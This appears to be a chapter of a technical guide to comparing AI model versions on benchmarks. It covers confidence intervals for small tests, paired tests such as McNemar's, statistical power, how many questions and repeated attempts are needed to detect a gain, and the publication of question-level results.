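The usual interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent marks approximately follows a bell curve. On a small test the approximation can be poor, especially near 0% or 100%, where the score can fall much further from the true pass rate on one side than on the other. The formula also uses the measured pass rate in place of the true one, which makes the interval unreliable near those extremes.

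Suppose a version gets 29 of 30 questions right. The formula gives an interval from 90.2% to 103.1%, but a pass rate can't exceed 100%. If the version gets all 30 right, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that the version is certain never to fail. A version with a true pass rate of 95% gets a perfect score on 21% of such tests, and the interval misses the true rate each time. Together with rare misses at low scores, this means that the "95%" interval contains that version's true pass rate only 78% of the time.

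Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluators should not use the central limit theorem with fewer than a few hundred questions. They drew 100 true pass rates uniformly between 0% and 100% and, for each one, simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 tests in all. They then checked how often various intervals contained the true pass rate. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller tests.

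Perfect and zero scores explain most of the shortfall at 100 questions. If true pass rates are spread evenly, every number of correct answers from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so 2 of the 101 possible results give an interval with no width. With three questions it is 2 of 4, so the usual interval misses the true pass rate at least half the time. The formula works better in the middle of the range. If a version's true pass rate is 50%, the interval from 100 questions contains it about 94% of the time. The problem is therefore small for our two versions, which scored in the seventies on 200 questions. It is larger for a 15-question competition where models get nearly everything right. Bowyer and colleagues applied the formula to results from one such competition and found both impossible and zero-width intervals.

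*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) reports a similar result for programs that sort texts into categories, where the same mathematics applies. When the true success rate was high and there were fewer than 50 texts, the usual interval often contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and in some cases 60% or less.

### Wilson and Bayesian intervals

For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two replacements. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, includes every true pass rate that would put the measured score within 1.96 standard errors. The difference from the usual method is that the standard error comes from the supposed true pass rate and not from the measured one. The formula is

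(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured pass rate and z is 1.96. For 29 out of 30, p is 0.967 and z²/n is 0.128. The centre of the interval is (0.967 + 0.064)/1.128 = 0.914, and the distance to each end is 0.080, so the interval runs from 83.3% to 99.4%.

If a version's true pass rate is 83.3%, its score on 30 questions has a standard error of 6.8 points. A score of 96.7% is 13.4 points higher, or 1.96 standard errors, so 83.3% is just inside the lower end of the interval.

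The Bayesian alternative first assumes that every pass rate between 0% and 100% is equally likely, then updates that assumption with the results. In this approach, called the beta-binomial model, the true pass rate has a beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + N − S after S correct answers out of N. For 29 out of 30, the distribution is Beta(30, 2), and its middle 95% runs from 83.3% to 99.2%. If we accept the starting assumption, there is a 95% probability that the true pass rate is in this range, which we can't say of an ordinary confidence interval.

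| Result | Usual formula | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 of 30 | 90.2% to 103.1% | 83.3% to 99.4% | 83.3% to 99.2% |
| 30 of 30 | 100% to 100% | 88.6% to 100% | 88.8% to 99.9% |
| 140 of 200 | 63.6% to 76.4% | 63.3% to 75.9% | 63.3% to 75.9% |

Anglin also found that the Wilson interval works well, as does a simpler method that adds two right and two wrong answers to the results before applying the usual formula. For grouped data, Anglin got accurate coverage by using the number of independent questions the test is equivalent to, and reducing that number further when there were few groups.

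Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Bayesian method for comparing two versions on a small test when only their totals are available. A computer draws a few thousand pass rates from each version's beta distribution, pairs them, and subtracts the old version's rate from the new version's. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval for the gap, and the share above zero is the probability that the new version is better. For 140 against 148, the interval is again about −5 to +13 percentage points, and the probability is about 81%. This is consistent with the p-value of 0.37, since it leaves a 19% chance that the new version is worse. The 81% also depends on the assumption that, before the test, the two pass rates were unrelated and could have been anything. Someone who expected successive versions to be nearly equal would consider a large gain less likely.

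On smaller tests, whether a gap is significant can depend on the method. Suppose the old version gets 26 of 30 right and the new one gets all 30. The usual formula gives the new score a standard error of zero, so z is 2.1, p is about 0.03 and the gap is significant. With the Bayesian method, the probability that the old version is better is 2.6%, and the 95% interval for the gap just includes zero. Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible results instead of using a bell curve, gives a p-value of 0.11, though Bowyer and colleagues consider it too cautious on small tests.

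### Objections and a partial reply

Bowyer and colleagues agree that the central limit theorem is good enough when its conditions hold, but say that nobody can easily tell in advance how many questions that requires. They deliberately give no exact cut-off, and argue that the alternatives are about as easy to use and no worse on large tests. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses Wilson intervals because many of its rates are close to zero, and notes that the two kinds of interval become nearly identical as the number of tasks grows.

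Another objection to the Bayesian method is that its starting assumption is arbitrary. Bowyer and colleagues reran their simulations with true pass rates clustered around particular values instead of spread evenly. The Bayesian intervals were too wide on small tests, but this error shrank quickly as the number of questions grew. An interval that is too wide is safer than one that is too narrow, although it can hide a real improvement.

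Arawjo compares many methods on simulated and real results from fewer than 100 questions, and also recommends the Wilson interval for a single 0-or-1 score. For question-by-question comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues propose a more elaborate Bayesian method, but Arawjo found that an older formula by the statisticians Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage, produced fewer false positives and ran much faster. Arawjo also warns against using bootstrap intervals on tests this small. These intervals come from repeatedly resampling the test results, and they were too narrow in almost every case, as Bowyer and colleagues had found.

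## What does comparing question by question add?

The totals of 140 and 148 don't show which questions each version got right. If the newer version solved everything the older one did plus eight more, the evidence of an improvement is much stronger than if the two versions solved largely different questions. A paired comparison uses this information by looking at the difference on each question.

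### The variance of a difference

Comparing question by question means subtracting the older version's mark from the newer version's on each question. The gap between their overall scores is the average of these differences, so its standard error depends on how much the differences vary.

Let a and b be the distances of the two marks from their own averages. The variance of the difference is the average of (b − a)², which expands to a² + b² − 2ab. The average of a² is the variance of A's marks, the average of b² is the variance of B's, and the average of ab is their covariance:

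Var(B − A) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

Dividing this variance by the number of questions and taking the square root gives the standard error of the gap. The unpaired formula leaves out the covariance term. If the two versions tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, the covariance is positive and the paired standard error is smaller than the unpaired one.

Miller points out that chance variation in one version's attempts is unrelated to chance variation in the other's, so the covariance between their scores comes only from their long-run pass rates on each question. Pairing therefore helps to the extent that the same questions are hard for both versions.

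In Miller's example, two models have no answer noise, their scores on individual questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the correlation between the models' scores is 0.5. Each variance is 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24. The variance of the difference falls from 1/6 without pairing to 1/12 with it, which makes the standard error about 29% smaller. (Miller's paper gives 1/9 instead of 1/12, which is an arithmetic slip.)

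### Only the discordant questions matter

With marks of 0 and 1, the difference on a question is +1 if only the newer version is right, −1 if only the older one is right, and 0 if they agree. Suppose the newer version gains G questions and loses L. The gap is (G − L)/n. The squared difference is 1 on every discordant question and 0 on the rest, so

Var(B − A) = (G + L)/n − ((G − L)/n)²

SE of the gap = √(G + L − (G − L)²/n) / n

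When two versions have similar scores, the term with (G − L)² is tiny, and the standard error depends almost entirely on the number of discordant questions. The table shows two ways the totals of 140 and 148 could have arisen.

| | Few discordant questions | Many discordant questions |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 138 | 118 |
| Only the newer version right | 10 | 30 |
| Only the older version right | 2 | 22 |
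| Both wrong | 50 | 30 |
| Gap | 4 points | 4 points |
| Standard error of the gap | 1.7 points | 3.6 points |
| 95% confidence interval | +0.7 to +7.3 | −3.0 to +11.0 |

The unpaired standard error was 4.5 points. We would get this value if the two versions' successes were independent, and we would then expect about 81 discordant questions.

### McNemar's exact test, step by step

The usual significance test for such data is McNemar's test, from 1947. For the first column of the table, it works like this:

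1. Count the questions that only the newer version got right (10) and those that only the older version got right (2).
2. Set aside the other 188. They add the same amount to both scores, so they are no evidence that either version is ahead.
3. Assume that the versions are equally good. Each of the 12 discordant questions is then equally likely to favour either one, like the flip of a fair coin.
4. Work out how often 12 flips would split at least as unevenly as 10 to 2. Of the 4,096 possible sequences, 66 have ten heads, 12 have eleven and one has twelve, which makes 79. Another 79 are as lopsided towards tails. The p-value is 158/4,096, or about 0.04.

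The improvement is therefore statistically significant. In the second column, 52 flips would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 22 about 33% of the time by chance, so the p-value is 0.33. The headline gap is 4 points in both columns.

The questions on which the versions agree affect the size of the gap but not the p-value. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with only 20 tasks. The new method fixes eight of the old method's failures and breaks one of its successes, so the p-value is again about 0.04, but the gain is 35 percentage points. If a 10-to-2 split came from a benchmark of 20,000 questions, the p-value would still be about 0.04, but the gain would be 0.04 percentage points.

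A significant difference on this test requires at least six discordant questions, however long the benchmark is. A split of 6 to 0 has a p-value of 0.03, but 5 to 0 has one of 0.06.

For larger counts, many researchers replace the coin flips with an approximation. They calculate (|G − L| − 1)²/(G + L) and compare it with the chi-square distribution, the distribution of a squared z. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) follows a common rule of using the exact test below 25 discordant questions and the approximation from 25 up. In *Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026), which studies pipelines where a model makes a second pass over another's answers, two set-ups scored 79.3% and 74.7% on the science benchmark GPQA, and the discordant questions split 16 to 7. The approximation gives 64/23 = 2.78 and a p-value of 0.095, while the totals alone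 would give a p-value of about 0.28. Pairing made the evidence for a difference considerably stronger, but the result was still not significant.

The exact test and the approximation occasionally fall on different sides of 5%. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared two open models, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, a benchmark about how everyday situations continue. Their scores differed by 0.46 points, with a p-value of 0.049 using the approximation (without subtracting the 1) and 0.054 using the exact test. That difference in p-values is too small to justify different conclusions. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 questions, the exact test was slightly cautious. It typically detected an improvement 76% of the time when the improvement was large enough that the approximation should have detected it 80% of the time.

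If the questions resemble a random draw, a significant result on McNemar's test supports claim 3 (fresh questions), because the discordant counts reflect both answer noise and question noise. But the test treats the discordant questions as independent coin flips, and pairing doesn't make them independent when questions come in groups. Kotawala looked at the ten best models on a public leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The models in fifth and sixth place were 1.88 points apart, with a p-value of about 0.00006, but much of the gap came from particular subjects. Treating each subject as a group makes the standard error 2.6 times as large, and z falls from about 4.0 to 1.6, which is not significant. The small p-value is still a fair guide to how the models would compare on more questions from the same 14 subjects. It is a much weaker guide to how they would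 compare on new subjects, and 14 groups are too few for a precise correction.

### The paired bootstrap and the permutation test

McNemar's test works only for marks of 0 and 1. Two common alternatives work for partial credit and for marks averaged over several attempts.

The paired bootstrap draws 200 questions at random from the 200 in the test, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps the two versions' marks on each question together and calculates the gap between their scores on the new set. After a few thousand repetitions, the range covering the middle 95% of the gaps is a 95% confidence interval.

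For the permutation test, the computer goes through the questions, swapping the two versions' marks on each with a 50% chance, and repeats this many times. If the versions are equally good, the swaps should make no systematic difference. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the gap is at least as large as the real one, in either direction.

With marks of 0 and 1, swapping the two models' marks changes something only on discordant questions, so the permutation test amounts to McNemar's exact test. The bootstrap gives nearly the same answer. Wang shows that when the two scores are close, both methods reduce to comparing (G − L)/√(G + L) with a bell curve. When G is 10 and L is 2, this is 8/√12, or about 2.3.

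McNemar's test is the simplest choice for right-or-wrong marks. For graded scores, Kotawala recommends the paired bootstrap, which also produces a confidence interval directly and can resample whole groups if the questions come in groups. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated, since the standard error of the differences is easy to calculate. The bootstrap is also unreliable on tests with fewer than 100 questions.

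### Wang's measurements of 100,000 model pairs

How much smaller the paired standard error is depends on the two models, but Wang found a surprisingly regular pattern. The study, first posted in December 2025 and since revised, draws on millions of question-level results from many benchmarks and covers more than 100,000 pairs of models. For models with similar scores, the paired standard error of the gap was usually close to the standard error of one model's own score:

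SE(A − B) ≈ SE(A) = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The unpaired standard error is √2 times as large, so pairing typically reduces the standard error by about 30%. For the older version's 140 out of 200, the rule gives a standard error of 3.2 points. That corresponds to about 42 discordant questions, between the 12 and 52 in the table. A gap of 4 points then has a p-value of about 0.22, compared with 0.37 from the unpaired formula.

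Wang explains the rule with a simple model of how hard the questions are. Suppose that both versions have the same pass rate, u, on a given question, and that u varies across questions according to a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution. This distribution is U-shaped, which means that most questions are either nearly always right or nearly always wrong. The calculation has three steps:

1. On a question with pass rate u, the chance that exactly one of the two versions is right is 2u(1 − u).
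2. In this distribution, u has a mean of p and a variance of p(1 − p)/2. The average of u² is the variance plus the squared mean, so the average of u(1 − u) is p − p² − p(1 − p)/2, or p(1 − p)/2.
3. Doubling this gives an expected share of discordant questions of p(1 − p), which is also the variance of one version's marks.

Half of each score's variance is question noise and half is answer noise. The question noise cancels in the gap between the two scores, so the gap's variance is the sum of the two halves of answer noise, which equals the variance of one score.

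When Wang grouped models by accuracy and plotted their pass rates on individual questions, the U-shaped curve fitted well. But the theory can't be the whole explanation, because it assumes that question noise cancels completely, and the rule also held in some low-temperature tests where question noise made up most of the noise in the gap. Wang says more data is needed to know how generally this holds.

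One exception is models that score close to chance on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU. They are mostly guessing, so they don't share easy and hard questions, and the noise is closer to the value from the unpaired formula. Two results on SWE-bench Verified were outliers because they came from a system that applied a fixed filter instead of drawing a new answer from the model. Low-temperature tests with step-by-step reasoning also departed from the curve. All the data come from benchmarks that grade answers as correct or incorrect, and the analysis doesn't correct for grouped questions.

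In Kotawala's 40 comparisons between five small open models on four benchmarks, an unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one, close to the factor of 2 that Wang's rule implies. But the factor ranged from 1.33 to 5.39 across individual comparisons. Among neighbours in the MMLU-Pro top ten, the correlation between two models' marks ranged from 0.45 to 0.99. Pairing reduces the standard error by about a quarter at 0.45 and by nine tenths at 0.99. The rule is useful for judging a gap when only the totals are available, but it can be far off for two versions that are almost the same model.

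### Why a single attempt limits the benefit

Successive versions of a model usually have similar strengths, so pairing cancels the question noise. It doesn't cancel the answer noise, which is separate for each version, so with one attempt per question, considerable noise often remains in the gap between their scores.

The extreme case is a version compared with itself. Each question has the same pass rate in both runs, so no question noise is left. If the older version again has an even chance on 40 questions and never varies on the rest, two runs will disagree on about 20 questions, and the gap between their scores has a standard error of 2.2 points. The same would be true when comparing the old version with a new one that had the same pass rate on every question.

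If pass rates are instead spread evenly from 0 to 1, two thirds of each score's variance is answer noise. Pairing can then remove at most a third of the gap's variance, which reduces the standard error by at most 18%. The two versions' marks can't correlate above 1/3, even if their pass rates match on every question. Correlations near 0.99, like the highest Kotawala found, are possible only if the models' answers hardly vary between attempts.

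In Wang's example from HumanEval, two models each solve about half of the problems. The gap between their scores must be at least about 11 points to be significant without pairing, and about 8 points with it. Much of the remaining noise is answer noise, which can be reduced by averaging several attempts at each question. On MATH500, where Wang had about 1,000 answers per question, the standard error from question noise after pairing was typically less than half the standard error from answer noise.

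### Two version gaps, tested twice

In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (2026), Yang and Jun Wang (not the Wang who measured the model pairs) used McNemar's exact test to compare model versions and then repeated the runs. They gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was valid, and the other had one changed value or assumption that made it impossible, such as a load greater than the beam could carry. The prompt didn't warn of flaws, but every reply had to end with "solved" or "cannot solve". A model got credit for rejecting the impossible problem.

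The researchers chose six comparisons between models after scoring the first nine pairs and before creating the other 21, so they based their main tests on those 21. They also raised the p-values because testing six comparisons makes a false positive more likely. Two of the comparisons showed significant gaps, both between an Anthropic model and an older version of it. About a day later, the researchers started a second round with the same prompts.

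| Newer and older version | First run: rejected only by newer / only by older | Retest: rejected only by newer / only by older |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 | 15 / 1 (p = 0.003) | 2 / 0 (p = 1) |
| Sonnet 5.5 and Sonnet 5 | 18 / 0 (p = 0.00005) | 9 / 0 (p = 0.016) |

The gap between Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 nearly vanished in the retest. Opus 5 rejected only 12 of the 30 impossible problems, after rejecting 23 in its first run and 26 and 29 in two further runs. Opus 4.8 rejected 9, up from 7. Opus 5 still solved 28 of the 30 valid problems, down from 29.

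The Sonnet gap persisted in the retest, but on less evidence, because a usage limit stopped the Sonnet 5 run early and left only 10 of the 21 problems to compare. On three of those, Sonnet 5 gave no reply, which the researchers counted as a failure to reject. Without those three, the split is 6 to 0, which isn't significant after adjusting for multiple tests.

Yang and Wang can't tell whether Anthropic changed the model behind the name Opus 5 or whether its answers vary more between runs than the first three runs suggested. Independent luck on each problem is unlikely to explain a fall from an average of 26 to 12, so the cause probably affected many problems at once. McNemar's test can't account for such a cause because it treats the discordant questions as independent coin flips. So a tiny p-value from one run of each version doesn't guarantee that a rerun the next day would still show the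 gap.

Comparing question by question also adds little when two models rarely disagree. GPT-6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Sol both rejected nearly every impossible problem and disagreed on only one of the 21, so there was almost no data for the test to use.

### Why developers should publish question-level results

McNemar's test takes a few lines of code, but it requires both versions' marks on every question, which developers seldom publish. The totals alone can't replace them. Suppose the newer version scored 148 and the older one 140. If the newer version gained eight questions and lost none, the p-value would be 0.008. At the other extreme, if it gained 60 and lost 52, the p-value would be about 0.5.

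Every evaluation already produces the data needed to compare models question by question. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that publishing these data should be standard practice and notes that evaluators routinely discard them after calculating the totals. To show that sharing is feasible, the researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

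One objection is that publishing questions and answers makes them more likely to end up in training data. The paper argues that evaluators can delay the release or restrict access to verified researchers, and that openness also helps others detect contamination. The objection matters little for a paired comparison, which needs only a list of question numbers and marks. Another objection is the extra work. Evaluators don't have to rerun the models, but someone has to convert, check and store the files, and the paper acknowledges that maintaining a shared archive takes sustained effort.

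Even published results can be hard to pair. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) introduced a common format and a shared database for evaluation results, which can include question-level files. They also reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a public evaluation suite, and compared each mark with the official one. On one benchmark, the official run and the rerun selected different examples despite following the same recipe, so they had no questions in common. On another, one model's official answers were empty and had all received zero, which a paired test would have counted as failures of the model. Missing settings are another obstacle. Across the 31 reporting formats in the database, an average of only 23% of entries stated the temperature.

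Some benchmarks, including SWE-bench, already release question-level results. Wang asks other leaderboards to do the same, ideally with several attempts per question. A developer who wants to keep the questions private could follow Miller's advice and report the paired standard error and the correlation alongside the gap. If answers are marked only right or wrong, it would be enough to add how many questions only the new version got right and how many only the old version did.

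## How many questions and attempts does it take to detect a gain?

Wang's rule of thumb gives a p-value of about 0.22 for the gap between 140 and 148 correct answers. The newer version may be no better, or 200 questions may be too few to detect its improvement. An evaluator can calculate before running a test how large an improvement it would probably detect.

### Statistical power

The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when there is a real improvement of a given size. Suppose the newer version is truly 4 points better on questions of this kind, and the measured gap has a standard error of 3.2 points. The measured gap is significant only if it exceeds about 6.3 points, so chance has to add more than 2 points to the true gap. That happens in about 23% of tests, which means about 77% fail to detect the improvement.

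Low power also makes the significant results misleading. In this example, every significant result that favours the newer version overstates the true 4-point gain by more than half, and their average is about 8 points. If the true gain were only 1 point, about 6% of tests would be significant, and nearly a fifth of those would favour the older version. If developers mostly publish significant results, the published gains will be too large on average.

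In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) studied GLUE, a suite of language tests that was popular at the time. For each test, they estimated the minimum detectable gain, which is the smallest gain over the best existing model that the test would detect with 80% power, the conventional target. For MRPC, a test with 1,725 examples, it was about 1.6 points, but papers that claimed a record on MRPC reported an average gain of only 0.6 points. Larger tests could detect smaller gains. On one with 9,796 examples, the minimum detectable gain was 0.7 points and the average reported gain was 1.0. The researchers estimated that only 46% of the comparisons they collected had adequate power, and suggested enlarging or retiring tests like MRPC.

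They also warn against calculating a test's power afterwards from the gap it measured, because a lucky result would make the test look more powerful than it was. The assumed gain should come from somewhere else, such as earlier improvements or the smallest gain that would matter in practice.

In 2024, Miller adapted the calculation to large language models, and Bjarnason and colleagues recommend it for choosing how many times to run an agent. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) advises researchers to calculate in advance how many cases they need to detect a clinically important difference.

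### Miller's sample-size formula

The minimum detectable gain is about 2.8 standard errors of the gap. A measured gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors to be significant. The true gain must be another 0.84 standard errors higher, because a measurement falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value only 20% of the time. For the developer's 200 questions, the standard error is 3.2 points, so the minimum detectable gain is about 9 points, more than twice the gap between the two versions.

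Miller turns this relationship into a formula for the number of questions:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

- n is the number of independent questions.
- δ is the true gain that the evaluator wants to detect, as a fraction (0.03 for 3 points).
- α is the chance of a significant result when the versions are equally good. For 5%, z_α/2 is 1.96.
- β is the chance of missing a true gain of δ, so the power is 1 − β. For 80% power, z_β is 0.84.
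- ω² is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two versions' long-run pass rates. This is the question noise that remains after pairing.
- σ_A² and σ_B² are the answer noise of a single attempt by each version, averaged over the questions.
- K_A and K_B are the numbers of attempts that each version makes at each question.

The middle bracket divided by n is the variance of the gap.

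In Miller's first example, the versions have no answer noise and ω² is 1/9. Detecting a gain of 3 points then requires 7.85 × (1/9)/0.03², or about 969 questions. Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions.

Miller's other example has 198 questions, like GPQA-Diamond, and adds answer noise of 1/6 for each version. With one attempt per question, the bracketed sum is 1/9 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 0.444. With ten attempts, it falls to 1/9 + 1/60 + 1/60 = 0.144, which lowers the minimum detectable gain from 13.2 to 7.5 points on the same questions.

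Both examples contain the arithmetic slip mentioned earlier, since Miller's assumptions imply that ω² is 1/12, not 1/9. With 1/12, the answers are 727 questions in the first example and 12.9 and 6.8 points in the second.

The formula applies to claim 3 (fresh questions). For claim 2 (the same questions), the evaluator can leave out ω². If the questions come in groups, the variances need the same kind of correction as the standard errors.

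The variances have to come from earlier data in which models attempted each question several times. Even then, a simple estimate of ω² is too high, because an average of a few attempts still contains some answer noise. In Wang's test on MATH500 with five attempts per question, estimates of the question noise that didn't correct for this were typically off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

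### What averaging attempts can and cannot do

Averaging K attempts at each question divides the answer noise by K but leaves the question noise unchanged. The table shows the effect for 200 questions under Miller's assumptions, with ω² corrected to 1/12.

| Attempts per question | Answer noise (variance) | Question noise (variance) | Minimum detectable gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.083 | 12.8 points |
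| 2 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 9.9 points |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.083 | 7.7 points |
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.083 | 6.8 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.083 | 5.7 points |

A second attempt at each question helps more than the next three together. Miller advises stopping once the remaining answer noise is much smaller than the question noise. If more questions are available, adding them is a better use of the same effort than adding attempts. With 2,000 answers in total, ten attempts at each of 200 questions can detect a gain of 6.8 points, while one attempt at each of 2,000 questions can detect a gain of 4.0 points.

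Treating the ten attempts at each question as independent results also makes p-values too small. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an extreme case in which every rerun gives the same answers. Suppose the questions that only one of the two models gets right split 10 to 2, for a p-value of 0.04. Ten identical reruns add no information, but pooling them gives a split of 100 to 20 and a p-value of less than one in a trillion.

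The mistake is also serious when answers vary. Under the assumptions in the table, pooling ten attempts would give a standard error of 1.4 points for the gap instead of 2.4. Two versions that were equally good overall would appear significantly different in about 24% of comparisons, not 5%. Averaging each version's attempts at each question, then running the permutation test or the paired bootstrap on these averages, avoids the problem.

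Averaging over many attempts can also make a very small difference statistically significant. Wang imagines 100 true-or-false questions on which model A has a 60% chance of being right each time and model B a 61% chance. One attempt per question isn't enough to tell the models apart, because the gap has a standard error of about 7 points. Enough attempts would establish the 1-point difference, but not whether it is large enough to matter.

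### Answer noise is usually the larger part

How much averaging helps depends on how much of the noise comes from the answers and how much from the questions. Wang found that in paired comparisons the answer noise usually exceeds the question noise, at least at temperatures between 0.7 and 1. Wang attributes this to current models being trained on similar data with similar methods, so the same questions tend to be hard for them.

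This table adds averaging to Wang's HumanEval example, in which two models each solve about half of the problems. The last column is the standard error multiplied by 2.8.

| Method | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for significance | Minimum detectable gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one attempt | 6 points | 11 points | about 15 points |
| Unpaired, averaged | 4 points | 8 points | about 11 points |
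| Paired, one attempt | 4 points | 8 points | about 11 points |
| Paired and averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points | about 3–6 points |

Pairing and averaging work much better together than separately, because pairing reduces the question noise and averaging reduces the answer noise.

The two models in training that Wang compared on SWE-bench Verified show the same effect. One of them scored higher throughout the training. An unpaired analysis of one attempt per task showed no meaningful difference. Pairing gave a z of 1.7, just short of significance. When Wang also averaged each model's results over five consecutive checkpoints, z rose to 3.5, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0005. That is close to what the formula predicts if the question noise is a sixth of the answer noise, as Wang had measured. (Consecutive checkpoints are slightly different models, so this isn't quite the same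 as repeating attempts with one version.)

Averaging over attempts helps less when most of the noise comes from the choice of questions, as on CRUXEval at a temperature of 0.2, or when the two versions are good at different things.

### Benchmarks in use in 2026

The next table shows the estimated minimum detectable gain, in points, for five benchmarks when both versions pass about 70% of the questions. The figures for one attempt use Wang's rule for paired comparisons. The other two columns assume that the standard error from question noise in the gap is half the standard error from answer noise. This assumption is somewhat pessimistic for MATH500 and very pessimistic for Wang's two models in training.

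| Benchmark | Questions | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (one year's problems) | 30 | 23 | 12 | 10 |
| Terminal-Bench | 89 | 14 | 7 | 6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

At a pass rate of 90%, the figures are about a third lower. All of them assume the questions are independent, and the bell-curve approximation is rough for AIME.

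Some testers already repeat small benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group, runs most models 16 times on GPQA-Diamond and 8 times on the hardest level of MATH. According to Kübler and colleagues, the testing firm Artificial Analysis was running the 30 problems of AIME'25 ten times in autumn 2025, and MMLU-Pro only once. This is a sensible way to divide the effort, but 30 problems are still less informative than several hundred, however many times testers repeat them.

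Repeating agent tasks is much more expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that one run of a leading model on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, can cost $2,829 before savings from caching. At that price, running an old and a new version ten times each would cost about $57,000.

For SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. They assumed a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the median in their data. For their steadiest agent, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, 8 runs would be enough to detect a 1-point gain. These numbers include only answer noise, so they apply to claim 2. If the question noise is as large as the table assumes, even unlimited runs would not be enough to reliably detect a 1-point gain on fresh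 tasks. For two versions as similar as Wang's models in training, the smallest gain that unlimited runs could reliably detect would be just under 1 point.

A single open-ended task can need even more runs. In the flight-delay experiment, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated that telling their agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker agent ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

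*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) measured how much models gained on the games of ARC-AGI-3 by revising their own harness, in 27 separate series of revisions. Each series is comparable to a question on a benchmark, because some series improve much more than others. The minimum detectable gain was 6.4 to 6.7 points. Evaluating every version of the harness ten times instead of once would have cost about $145,000 more, and the researchers estimated that even unlimited repeats would have lowered the minimum detectable gain only to about 5.9 points. Running more series would have lowered it more than repeating the evaluations.

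Evaluators can also save money by running fewer tasks, but the number they can skip varies greatly between benchmarks. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) replayed published results task by task to see when a partial run would have matched the full benchmark's result on which of two agents scored higher. The partial run had to keep both kinds of error to 5% or less, include tasks from every group, and leave no more than a quarter of comparisons undecided. AppWorld, which tests how well agents use apps, needed only 15% of its tasks, while SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. Even a partial run that always matched the full benchmark would only reproduce its result, which may itself be due to chance.

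Kübler and colleagues suggest removing questions that the versions are unlikely to answer differently, since these add to the cost of the test but give almost no evidence about which version is better. Their method cut MMLU-Pro by almost half and kept most of the questions that only one of the two models answered correctly. They designed it for comparing a model with compressed copies of itself, where it is easier to predict which answers might change. The gap between versions is larger on the shortened test than on the full one, so it doesn't measure the gain on the original benchmark.

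### Are a few very hard problems enough?

Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, and even 1,000 would be a lot for an agent benchmark. One defence of such small tests is that models can't solve the tasks by guessing. A model that guesses on 100 multiple-choice questions with four options will typically get between 21 and 29 right, but one that guesses its way through a long programming task will fail every time, so any success is informative.

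This argument is right about the first successes. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks, earlier versions failed all of them in many attempts, and a new version solves three in a single run. McNemar's test on one run of each version gives a p-value of 0.25, because it uses only the three discordant tasks. But the earlier failures are also evidence, and if the new version had only a 1% chance of solving each task, it would solve three or more in about one run in 9,000. So the evidence for an improvement on these tasks is strong, as long as the solutions were not in the training data and the grader worked properly.

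Wang points out that if success is very unlikely, both versions usually score zero, so the scores provide almost no evidence about which is better. After the first successes, the scores are as noisy as on any other small benchmark. If two versions disagree on 16 of 89 tasks, the gap between their scores has a standard error of about 4.5 points, however hard those tasks are.

Faulty tasks also matter more on a small benchmark. Some tasks that look too hard for any model may be faulty. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, including instructions and graders that did not match what the task required. After the corrections, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking barely changed.

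For small, hard benchmarks, Wang suggests getting more information from each task. An agent may work for hours and receive a single mark of 0 or 1, whereas a human interviewer learns a lot from a few hard problems by watching how the candidate solves them. Evaluators could give credit for intermediate steps, or read the agent's work to check whether it found the solution or remembered it.

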